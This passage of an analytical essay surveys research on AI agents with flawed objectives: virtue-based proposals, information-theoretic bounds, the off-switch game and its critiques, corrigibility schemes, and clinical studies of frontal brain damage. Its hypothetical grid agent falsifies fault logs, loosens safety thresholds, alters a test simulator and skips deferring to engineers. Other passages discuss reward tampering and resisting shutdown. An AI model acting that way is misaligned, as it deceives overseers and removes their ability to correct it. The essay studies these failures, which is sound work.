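| Admit it tactfully and leave out a detail | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Lie, to gain a position that makes honesty easy | 1 | 3 | 4 |

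The agent chooses the tactful answer. It will give up a little honesty now for a lot more later, but never more than 3 points, because the future can't be worth more than that.

The formula has no term for the number in the fault log. If we added the grid agent's goal as a third term with no upper limit, a large enough fall in that number would outweigh any amount of dishonesty. The rule therefore protects people by replacing the flawed goal, and doesn't show that honesty would make up for one the agent still had.

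The author also argues that values of this form would be unusually stable. If a government promotes democracy with a secret police force, the police may grow powerful and corrupt the government, whereas promoting democracy democratically strengthens the habits the government wants to keep. No experiment yet supports this argument, and it may apply to vices too. The author accepts that some harmful ways of acting also spread themselves. Cruelty often breeds cruelty, so an agent that promoted cruelty cruelly could be just as stable.

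### Pursuing peace peacefully

*Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned*, an essay by Ammann, comes closer to deriving good conduct from instrumental reasoning itself. Ammann contrasts two models of an agent. A Cartesian agent stands apart from the world, like a player outside a video game, and judges each action by its effects on that world. An embedded agent is part of the world, so its actions can also change the agent itself.

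Suppose an agent's goal is global peace. If it reasons in the Cartesian way, it might decide to conquer everyone first and impose peace afterwards. An embedded agent would notice that conquest is likely to make it greedier and more violent, and so worse at keeping the peace. Thinking about means therefore gives it a reason to pursue peace peacefully.

The argument is persuasive for peace because the agent's own peaceful behaviour is part of a peaceful world. Most goals don't include the agent's own behaviour in this way. If the grid agent falsifies an entry today, it may become more willing to falsify entries tomorrow, which would help it keep the number low. Thinking about its future character therefore gives it a reason to practise deceit. Concern for its character restrains an agent only if it wants a good character or has one of the few goals that require one.

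Even the peace-loving agent might get round the problem by conquering the world and then shutting itself down, leaving a gentler successor in charge. Also, not every AI system forms habits as people do. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so telling one lie wouldn't make it a more practised liar unless the lie stayed in its memory or became part of later training. Ammann leaves open which combinations of means and ends would be both stable and safe.

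### Whether a virtuous agent would seek power

Bostrom and Omohundro's argument about power concerns agents that want to bring about some outcome, so it might not apply to an agent that mainly wants to act honestly or kindly. *Aligning to Virtues* (2026) supports this idea by comparing virtues with the alternatives. An AI that pursues outcomes has an incentive to gain power over people who disagree with it, and one that only obeys its user will harm others on request. Fixed rules are often too strict or too lax. For instance, a rule against lying permits an agent to mislead people with true statements, but an honest agent tries to make sure they understand. A grid agent that was honest in this fuller sense wouldn't turn off the sensors before a storm.

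Sceptics reply that power is useful to virtuous agents too. A generous agent could give away more if it owned more, and an agent that valued equality could take over the world to enforce it. Defenders answer that this treats a virtue as a quantity to maximise, whereas a generous person shares what she has and doesn't steal to share more.

The distinction is real, but developers would have to train an agent to be generous in the second sense, and the two kinds of generosity might look alike until the agent had a chance to rob the bank. Virtuous agents also have to make plans. A loyal friend organising a birthday party has to work out how to get everyone there, and that planning is harmless. But if loyalty led an AI to protect its friends from every possible danger, the task would have no natural end, and more power would always help. Its virtues would then have to limit how it did the task,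 as well as motivate it to take the task on.

An agent can also use a virtue to excuse aggression. One commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* notes that an agent could decide its opponent had broken his word and that attacking him was therefore just. Another points out that people who agree on the words "integrity" and "honor" disagree enormously about how to apply them.

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, presents part of the dispute as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about a hypothetical AI that learns much as a human brain does and is rewarded, as people are, by a sense of others' approval. The pessimist suspects that people are honest largely because they can imagine getting caught and feeling ashamed. On this view, a far more capable AI could make plans in which getting caught was almost unthinkable, so nothing would hold it back.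 If it wanted admiration, it might even brainwash people into admiring it.

The optimist replies that people also take pride in living up to the standards of someone they can't influence, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. An AI couldn't brainwash such a figure, so this pride would give it no reason to seek power and could counterbalance desires that do. The pessimist doubts that such pride would last, because people with unchecked power or no social contact often become unhinged. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he had great power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed "pretty sane and humble", though his power was never absolute.

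Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether the pessimist's problem is real. He also worries that an AI's desires for outcomes would gradually eliminate its virtues, even if it started with both. This would be especially bad if the AI's goal were flawed, because its safety would then depend on those virtues.

### How much would have to be right

None of these proposals shows that good reasoning about means is enough to keep an AI safe. Each assumes the agent already cares about honesty, kindness, obedience or its own character, and an agent that doesn't could use the same reasoning to do harm. But Carlsmith's proposal gives some reason to think that a small set of sound values could be enough, at least for an agent with limited options.

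A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* doubts that giving an AI virtues would make the developers' job much easier. If they could reliably give it the right virtues, they could probably also make it value humanity the way people want, and then they wouldn't need the virtues as a substitute. Carlsmith's distinction between sorting and searching suggests a reply. A goal for the whole future has to be right even when a very powerful agent pushes it to extremes, whereas a refusal has to be right only in the situations the agent will meet, and developers can limit those situations. The reply is weaker when the agent also has a bad goal, because the agent will then look for situations where the refusal doesn't apply.

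The grid agent would need more than a dislike of false records. It would have to care whether the engineers were misled, even by true statements or by programs it had written. It would have to care about this more than about any possible improvement in the number, and keep caring after an upgrade made it better at finding excuses. Even then it might do harm without misleading anyone, such as by cutting power to a village with unreliable lines and openly recording a planned disconnection. To rule that out, it would need some concern for the people who use the electricity. These values are much less than a complete and correct view of what the future should be like, but a good deal more than skill at choosing means.

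## Mathematical models of agents with flawed or uncertain objectives

The grid agent's choices have depended on invented numbers, such as 100 for taking control of the fault log. Researchers have also tried to prove general results about agents with flawed objectives. Some study agents that pursue a flawed objective as well as they can, and find that more skilled agents tend to produce worse outcomes. Others study agents that are uncertain about their objective and so let people correct them. This second group's results give the best mathematical support for the idea that good reasoning could keep an agent safe.

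### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must tell a very capable agent about what the designer wants before the agent's objective is safe to pursue. In their model, an outcome is a whole course of future events. The true reward *r*\* scores each outcome from −1 to 1 by how much the designer likes it. Nobody can write *r*\* down exactly, so the agent receives a proxy reward *r̂*. The agent knows its environment well and picks the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

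Their main example is a coding agent, much like the grid agent, whose score depends on the number of outages and on passing tests in a simulator. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which does reduce outages, and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

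Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines, neither of which assumes any knowledge of what the designer wants. The first is the best an agent could do if it also knew nothing about its environment. A robot with an untrained controller, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The value of this baseline, *V*₀, represents how things were before anyone deployed an AI. The second is an agent that understands its environment thoroughly but optimises an objective unrelated to the designer's. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images, for example, might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The second baseline's average true reward, *V̄*, is close to zero and far below *V*₀. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† between *V̄* and *V*₀.

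Their first theorem says that if the agent's performance reaches *V*†, then

I(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(Bern(*V*†) ‖ Bern(*V̄* + *σ̄*/2)).

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, *p* is the attainability of the easiest outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that an agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The symbol *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent optimises an unrelated objective. Bern(*x*) is the distribution of a coin flip that lands heads with probability *x*, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

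Suppose *V*† is 0.5, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.01, and attainability is one in a million. The KL term is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

Dividing by one in a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simple version of the proof shows why attainability matters so much. It involves a million locked rooms full of boxes, and in each room one box in a hundred is safe to open. The designer must write the agent's instructions before anyone knows which room will be unlocked, so instructions that cover only a few rooms will almost certainly be useless. To give the agent even a 50% chance of opening a safe box, the designer must supply an average of 2.33 bits per room.

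But 2.3 million bits is less than a third of a megabyte, about as much as the text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues call the amount of information "prohibitive" because they have far more extreme values in mind:

| *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 | Attainability | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| One in a million | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

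They expect such values because an outcome for the coding agent includes every future prompt, piece of data and log entry, so specifying one outcome might take terabytes. Any particular outcome is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan covering perhaps millions or billions of safe outcomes, each requiring terabytes.

The table is a reason for some caution about the first part of this estimate. Making *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 ten thousand times smaller multiplies the information by only about four. For the KL term to reach terabytes, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in a number with trillions of digits. That may be true if an outcome can be any string of data, since nearly all such strings are gibberish. But a designer may not need to use information to rule out gibberish that no plan would ever produce.

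### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem avoids this complication by assuming that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is good would reveal nothing about a future that differs from it by a single email. Real preferences aren't like that, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

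Their second theorem therefore allows some generalisation. It sorts outcomes into groups, so that every outcome in a group has the same reward and different groups have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the attainability of the easiest group to reach. They argue that this may help very little, because if each plan leads to one definite outcome, and similar outcomes are always attainable or unattainable together, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

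That is plausible for narrow groups, such as futures that differ only by a comma in a log file, but doubtful for broad ones. There are many ways to keep a hospital supplied with power, and if a storm rules out one, another will often work. If the agent could reach the easiest group half the time, the bound in the example would fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than five. Five bits might not be enough, because the theorem gives only a minimum. So the argument that a prohibitive amount of information is needed depends on whether the good outcomes are scattered or come in large, easily reached groups, which the theorem does not determine.

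The theorem also covers only objectives that the designer fixes in advance and that score only outcomes. It doesn't apply to objectives that score actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. It also doesn't cover what a trained system will do once its learning has stopped, since such a system may not be optimising any objective over outcomes. Marklund and colleagues leave that question for future work.

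### Why a little optimisation can help

Marklund and colleagues present their first theorem as a formal version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They then prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies are in fact better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy reward with which a suitably restrained agent does better than *V*₀.

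The restrained agent starts with a mixture of uninformed policies and shifts probability towards the ones that score well, but incurs a penalty for moving far from where it began. It does best by multiplying each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × its proxy score), then rescaling the results to add up to one. Here λ is the optimisation pressure.

Suppose the grid agent has three plans. Doing nothing has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.4. Trimming trees near the lines has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.8. Loosening the safety thresholds has a proxy score of 3 and a true value of −1. The agent rarely chooses this third plan at first.

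| e^λ | Do nothing | Trim trees | Loosen thresholds | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pressure) | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20% | 78% | 2.5% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 8% | 77% | 15% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5% | 95% | −0.91 |

A little pressure helps because it mostly moves the agent from doing nothing to trimming trees. With a lot of pressure, the agent nearly always picks the dangerous plan. Even at the best level in the table, the chance of the dangerous plan has risen from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent, so an agent can improve on average while becoming less safe.

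Developers already restrain optimisation in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to an earlier version of itself during reinforcement learning or by stopping training early. But the theorem doesn't specify how much optimisation pressure is right, and it shows only that *some* proxy will work. The proxy in the proof is a weak copy of the true reward with random noise added, but a real proxy's errors may be worst among the outcomes a capable agent would search for, as with an outage count that the agent can lower by disabling protection.

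### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why an agent's performance might improve at first and then fall, even if the agent makes no exotic plans. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the agent eventually can improve those attributes only by taking resources from the others.

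Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the limit on resources is that their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

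| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The site gets better at first because revenue and engagement had been low. It then gets worse than it was at the start, even though the score keeps rising. Anyone who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective was good.

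Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both hold, optimising any objective that omits an attribute eventually leads to the loss, whatever method the agent uses. A more skilful agent would presumably reach it sooner.

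Two changes help. If the agent keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in its objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange, since the agent would have to leave alone many things its designers haven't thought of. Alternatively, people can keep updating the objective so that it names the attributes they currently care about most. In the example, they would add well-being once it began to run short.

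Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates guarantee steady improvement, but only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the agent might do anything to raise its score, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee. If people can combine both changes, the process ends at the best possible state. These results all depend on the agent letting people change its objective or turn it off.

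### Treating the objective as evidence

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes a design meant to give AI agents a reason to accept correction. The agent's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behavior. Writing an objective is also human behavior, so such an agent would treat its objective as evidence of what its designer wanted.

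*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) works out how an agent could use that clue. In the paper's example, Alice trains a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly along dirt paths and to avoid grass. There is no lava where she trains it, so her reward function doesn't include any. If Rob later encounters lava and follows the reward literally, it will go straight through.

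The method assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour *in the training environment*. If her true preferences were *r*\*, the probability that she would write a given reward is proportional to e^(β × *v*). Here *v* is how good the resulting training behaviour is by the standard of *r*\*, and β is how skilled the agent assumes she is at designing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule and the reward she wrote to infer what she may have wanted.

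Suppose Rob starts out 80 per cent confident that Alice doesn't mind lava. There was no lava in training, so she could have written the same reward even if she hated lava. Her reward is therefore no evidence either way, and Rob should remain 80 per cent confident. Rob learns much more about grass, because a designer who liked grass probably wouldn't have written a reward that kept her robot off it.

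Doubt alone may not make Rob cautious enough. If crossing the lava gains 10 points when Alice doesn't mind it and loses 20 when she does, it gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, so an agent that maximises its average score will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities. In their simulations on small grids, the agent avoided the lava. It also coped with a kind of reward hacking. When two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some squares, the agent headed for a target that both recognised.

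The grid agent could reason in the same way. If it had no means of altering the fault log during training, "few recorded outages" and "few real outages" would fit its score equally well. It would notice that the two can differ once it can edit the log, and avoid relying on either reading. But it would have to remember what training was like and consider the right alternative.

### The off-switch game

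An agent that guesses carefully can still be wrong, so people will want to be able to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent would allow this. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the robot off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

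Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human gets it wrong a tenth of the time, deferring is worth

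0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6.

The robot still does best by deferring. It would prefer to switch itself off only if the human were wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human judges perfectly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. Such a human presses the switch only when the action would do harm, so being stopped serves the robot's goal of doing what is best for the human. Good reasoning about means therefore leads this robot to accept correction.

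For a human who makes mistakes, they derive a formula for the advantage of deferring over the next best option, assuming that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

E[*π*′] measures how closely the human's approval tracks the real value of the action, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the human is a good judge, but not when the robot is fairly sure and the human often overrules it for no good reason. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can judge quite well what it should do and the toddler can't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

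The situation would be different if the car's passenger were an engineer. But the car has to work out which kind of passenger it has, and an overconfident agent may treat the engineer like the toddler.

### Why deference fades

An agent that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, since both acting and deferring are worth 10. With a judge who errs a tenth of the time, it loses 1 by asking. What happens between doubt and certainty is easiest to see by varying the agent's confidence that the action is good:

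| Confidence | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to one who errs a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With the fallible judge, the agent stops deferring once it is more than about 95 per cent confident. Designers can't solve this by keeping the agent as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that extra doubt makes the agent less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from.

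Whether the agent should stop deferring depends on whether its confidence is justified. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when people make mistakes, a robot with a good model of people can always do better for them by working out what they really want than by following orders literally. But if the robot is wrong about what people care about or how rational they are, its performance can suffer badly, so Milli and colleagues favour robots that err on the side of obedience.

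In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) turns this dependence on the agent's starting beliefs into a serious objection. His example is an assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer is bound to be right. But she might mishear the question, hide what she wants or deceive herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book without asking. However small that chance is, an assistant that is confident enough in the booking won't ask.

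Letting the assistant hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself doesn't help. With a 2 per cent chance of a misleading answer, it would book the hotel regardless of what she said. A refusal would probably be sincere, but an unwanted booking would leave her only 5 worse off on average, while missing a stay she wanted would leave her 45 worse off. An agent may therefore be willing to consult people and then ignore them. That matters little for a hotel, but Neth also considers an agent that is fairly sure people would accept a permanently orange sky in exchange for stopping climate change.

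Russell's proposal was meant to spare designers from writing down the correct reward. Neth points out that they must now give the agent suitable starting beliefs about what people want, which may be just as hard. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already described cases in which a programmer's mistake in those beliefs, or in the set of rewards the agent considers, removes the agent's reason to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Carey wants shutdown to depend on much less, such as one short piece of code that engineers can check.

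A rational agent might not defer even to a perfect judge. According to Neth, the proof assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid information, because the information might mislead it. The cautious robot in inverse reward design avoided the lava by giving extra weight to bad possibilities, so the proof doesn't cover it. Such a robot might still let itself be switched off, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

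### Unsure about the wrong thing

A related dispute is over *fully updated deference*, the worry that an agent will have no further reason to defer once it has learned all it can. If the agent has learned what people want, it arguably no longer needs correcting. But people want an off switch mainly in case something went wrong, and an agent that learned the wrong thing would be just as confident.

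*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay about a disagreement between Russell's research centre and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI whose builders believe it tries to satisfy their preferences. The AI actually plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and it isn't quite sure what that colour is. This uncertainty gives it reason to study people and perhaps ask them questions, but nothing it learns about the colour will lead it to give up the paperclips, because it was never in doubt about making them.

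However much doubt an agent has, the doubt won't make it safe unless it includes doubt about what the agent actually has wrong. For example, an agent unsure whether the engineers want a weekly or monthly fault count is no more likely to question whether the count matters than an agent that is sure.

### Private information

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may avoid oversight even when it wants exactly what the human wants and the human reasons without error.

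In one of their examples, a human wants help deleting files. The human's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The AI has some code that is equally likely to be of an older or a newer type, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
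| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI acts alone because it knows that older code can do little damage, and the human doesn't know which type of code the AI has.

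The AI could fix this by telling the human which type it has. The human could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general when the AI can communicate everything it has observed. Two partial remedies, giving the human more information and letting the two exchange a limited amount, never lower their best average payoff, but they can make the AI defer *less*. The grid agent reads thousands of sensors, so telling the engineers everything it has observed may be impractical.

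Asking also takes people's time. Garber and colleagues note that the main results of the original game require human feedback to be free. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for asking and for human oversight, and gives both sides private information. Such penalties matter most when the agent is already fairly confident. At 90 per cent confidence in the earlier table, deferring to the fallible judge is worth only 0.9 more than acting, so a penalty of 1 per question would stop the agent asking.

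### Recent attempts to repair deference

Some later work defends the value of uncertainty in more realistic settings. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's choice as a signal from which the robot estimates what the human wants. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about this. Uncertainty is therefore necessary, which is a good reason not to build systems that ignore it, but the hotel assistant shows that it isn't sufficient.

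*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent of Russell's kind will shut down whenever an alert human would want it to. The human must not request shutdown unnecessarily. The agent must be able to shut itself down, know what the human has observed, and be able to determine the human's values from its own observations. An agent that met this last condition would have little uncertainty left, so the proof gives limited assurance about agents that have misunderstood people's values.

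Other researchers want obedience that doesn't depend on what the agent believes people would like. They often call the property they want *corrigibility*, which includes tolerating correction and not deceiving the people who might provide it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites a narrower formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem difficult, since it would be easy to build an agent that only had to shut down when told to.

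*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can secure corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point per step by doing its job, and earns 0 from then on if someone shuts it down. It can also tamper with its reward so that every later step earns 3. An agent that maximises its total reward will tamper, and then it has more to lose from being shut down. The paper proposes giving the agent several rewards in a strict order of priority, with safety first. The agent considers its task only when choosing among actions that are equally good by the safety rewards, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for resisting shutdown.

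*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with Russell's. ("Non-Archimedean" means that one value can outrank another so completely that no amount of the second makes up for a loss of the first.) Its agent is still unsure of the human preferences it serves, but it also receives an explicit instruction about shutdown. Its preferences about shutdown are meant to be independent of its preferences about everything else. If they are, being confident that Alice would like the hotel gives the hotel assistant no reason to ignore an order to stop.

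A strict order of values seems more promising than doubt alone, because it can still restrain an agent that is confident and wrong. But it relies on the agent having the right value at the top. That value is much like the action-directed values Carlsmith hopes developers can instil, and it may share their difficulties, such as loopholes and excessive caution.

### The aim behind the doubt

All the versions of the off-switch game described here assume that the agent wants what is best for the human. Garber and colleagues call this shared payoff a key feature of the framework, along with the agent's uncertainty about what the payoff is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the shared payoff from the start, and the results calculated above depend heavily on it.

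Suppose the grid agent, whose only objective is a low number in the fault log, must decide whether to take the action that is worth +10 to people with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The action would lower the number, which is worth 10 to the agent whether or not anyone is hurt. Acting at once is therefore worth 10 to the agent, while deferring to a perfect judge is worth 6, because she would approve the action 60 per cent of the time. The agent acts without deferring, although it is just as unsure as before about what the engineers want.

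The agent would still consult the engineers for its own purposes. For example, it would have a reason to ask them whether a change to the code would raise or lower the count if they could tell and it couldn't. This could look very much like deference until the engineers objected to something the agent was sure would help.

Russell's proposal therefore shows that an agent can be safe while being wrong about many particular things people want, provided it has one sound final goal, a reasonable idea of what it might be wrong about, and people who judge well enough to correct it. This improves on having to specify every preference in advance. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest continual learning about preferences, so that less depends on the original objective. But in the models, the designer writes in the sound goal. Developers of language models can't do that, and as Neth notes, nothing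 in the design of these systems obviously corresponds to the decision rules that the proofs assume. They would have to train an agent to care what people want, and then find out whether it does care or has only learned to ask people what they want.

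## Clinical evidence on people who reason well and act badly

An agent that has learned to ask people what they want may still not care about the answer. Some people can similarly explain what it would be wise or decent to do, and then do something else. Researchers have looked for this gap in people with damage to the front of the brain, psychopathy or addictions. A person who reasons well and still behaves badly would show that good reasoning isn't always enough. But it is hard to establish that someone's reasoning is fully intact, and the most famous case looks less clear now than it once did.

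### A man who passed the tests

A man whom researchers call EVR managed the finances of a home-building firm and was happily married with two children. Then surgeons removed a large brain tumour, along with damaged tissue from his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. His intelligence stayed well above average, but at work he could now spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date or by size. He lost job after job and, against his friends' advice, put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* reports that he went bankrupt and that his wife and friends abandoned him.

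In *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient with Acquired Sociopathy Due to Ventromedial Frontal Damage* (1991), Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether the patient had forgotten how people ought to behave or could no longer reason about it.

| What the test measured | Example | EVR's result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of options | How to keep a spouse from getting angry about a broken flowerpot | As good as the comparison group |
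| Awareness of consequences | What happens after a bank teller hands over too much money | Better than the comparison group |
| Means–ends problem solving | How a newcomer to a neighbourhood came to have good friends there | No sign of impairment |
| Predicting social events | Which cartoon panel shows the likeliest outcome of a scene | As good as the comparison group |
| Moral judgement | Whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, and why | Between stages 4 and 5 on a five-stage scale, a high score |

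In the first four tests, EVR had to describe or predict, but not choose what to do himself. After one session in which he had listed plenty of workable options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. In real life he would have had to choose, and then choose again once other people reacted. Damasio noticed that EVR also felt very little, even about his own misfortunes, and suspected that without feelings he couldn't give some options more weight than others.

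EVR's case shows that a person can describe good means to an end and fail to use them. But he isn't much like an agent with a flawed goal, because he failed at his own projects as badly as at his duties to others, while the grid agent pursues its goal steadily.

### What larger studies of frontal damage found

Later studies of groups of patients found problems that EVR's tests had missed or that he didn't have. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that people with ventromedial damage come up with fewer effective solutions to real-world problems, especially social ones. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 such patients were worse than 23 healthy volunteers at reading emotion from nonverbal expression. But *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model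 of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* cites evidence that damage to an overlapping region leaves people's knowledge of social norms intact. These patients have trouble changing their behaviour when a choice that used to be rewarded no longer is, even though they understand the rules of the task.

*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea that these patients plan normally. In the study, 10 patients with ventromedial damage, 8 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people each played 40 games of four-in-a-row against a computer. Patients with the two kinds of damage score about the same on standard tests of memory, reasoning and attention. In the game, the ventromedial group had a median rating of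 −66, compared with 34 for the other patients and 28 for the healthy players. On the scale used for chess, a player rated 100 below an opponent can expect to win about 36 per cent of the points.

Holton and colleagues fitted a model of planning to each player's moves and found evidence that the ventromedial patients more often overlooked important patterns on the board. These patients also seemed to look fewer moves ahead than the other patients. They looked fewer moves ahead than the healthy players too, but that difference could have been due to chance. The groups were small, but playing this game well doesn't depend on caring about other people, so EVR may have had a planning problem that his tests were too simple to detect.

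A gambling task points to a different weakness. Players choose cards from several decks, some of which bring large immediate wins but lose money over time. As *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* explains, patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing these decks even after repeated losses. To test whether the patients were greedy for rewards or indifferent to punishment, researchers made the penalties immediate and the rewards delayed. The patients still chose badly, which suggests that later consequences of either kind have little influence on them. Prudence would not restrain an agent like that, because its forecasts would have little effect on what it did.

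In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) asked 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people to choose between resting for a small reward and squeezing a handgrip for a larger one. In half the trials the reward went to the participant, and in the other half to a stranger. The ventromedial patients earned about as much for themselves as the others did, but about a quarter less for the stranger. These patients could evidently weigh effort against reward, and the choices differed only in who benefited, so weak planning can't easily explain why they earned less for the stranger.

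Of the findings on frontal damage, this comes closest to describing an agent with sound reasoning and worse goals. But the effect depended on the exact location of the damage. Damage in one area towards the side of the region was associated with relatively *more* willingness to work for the stranger.

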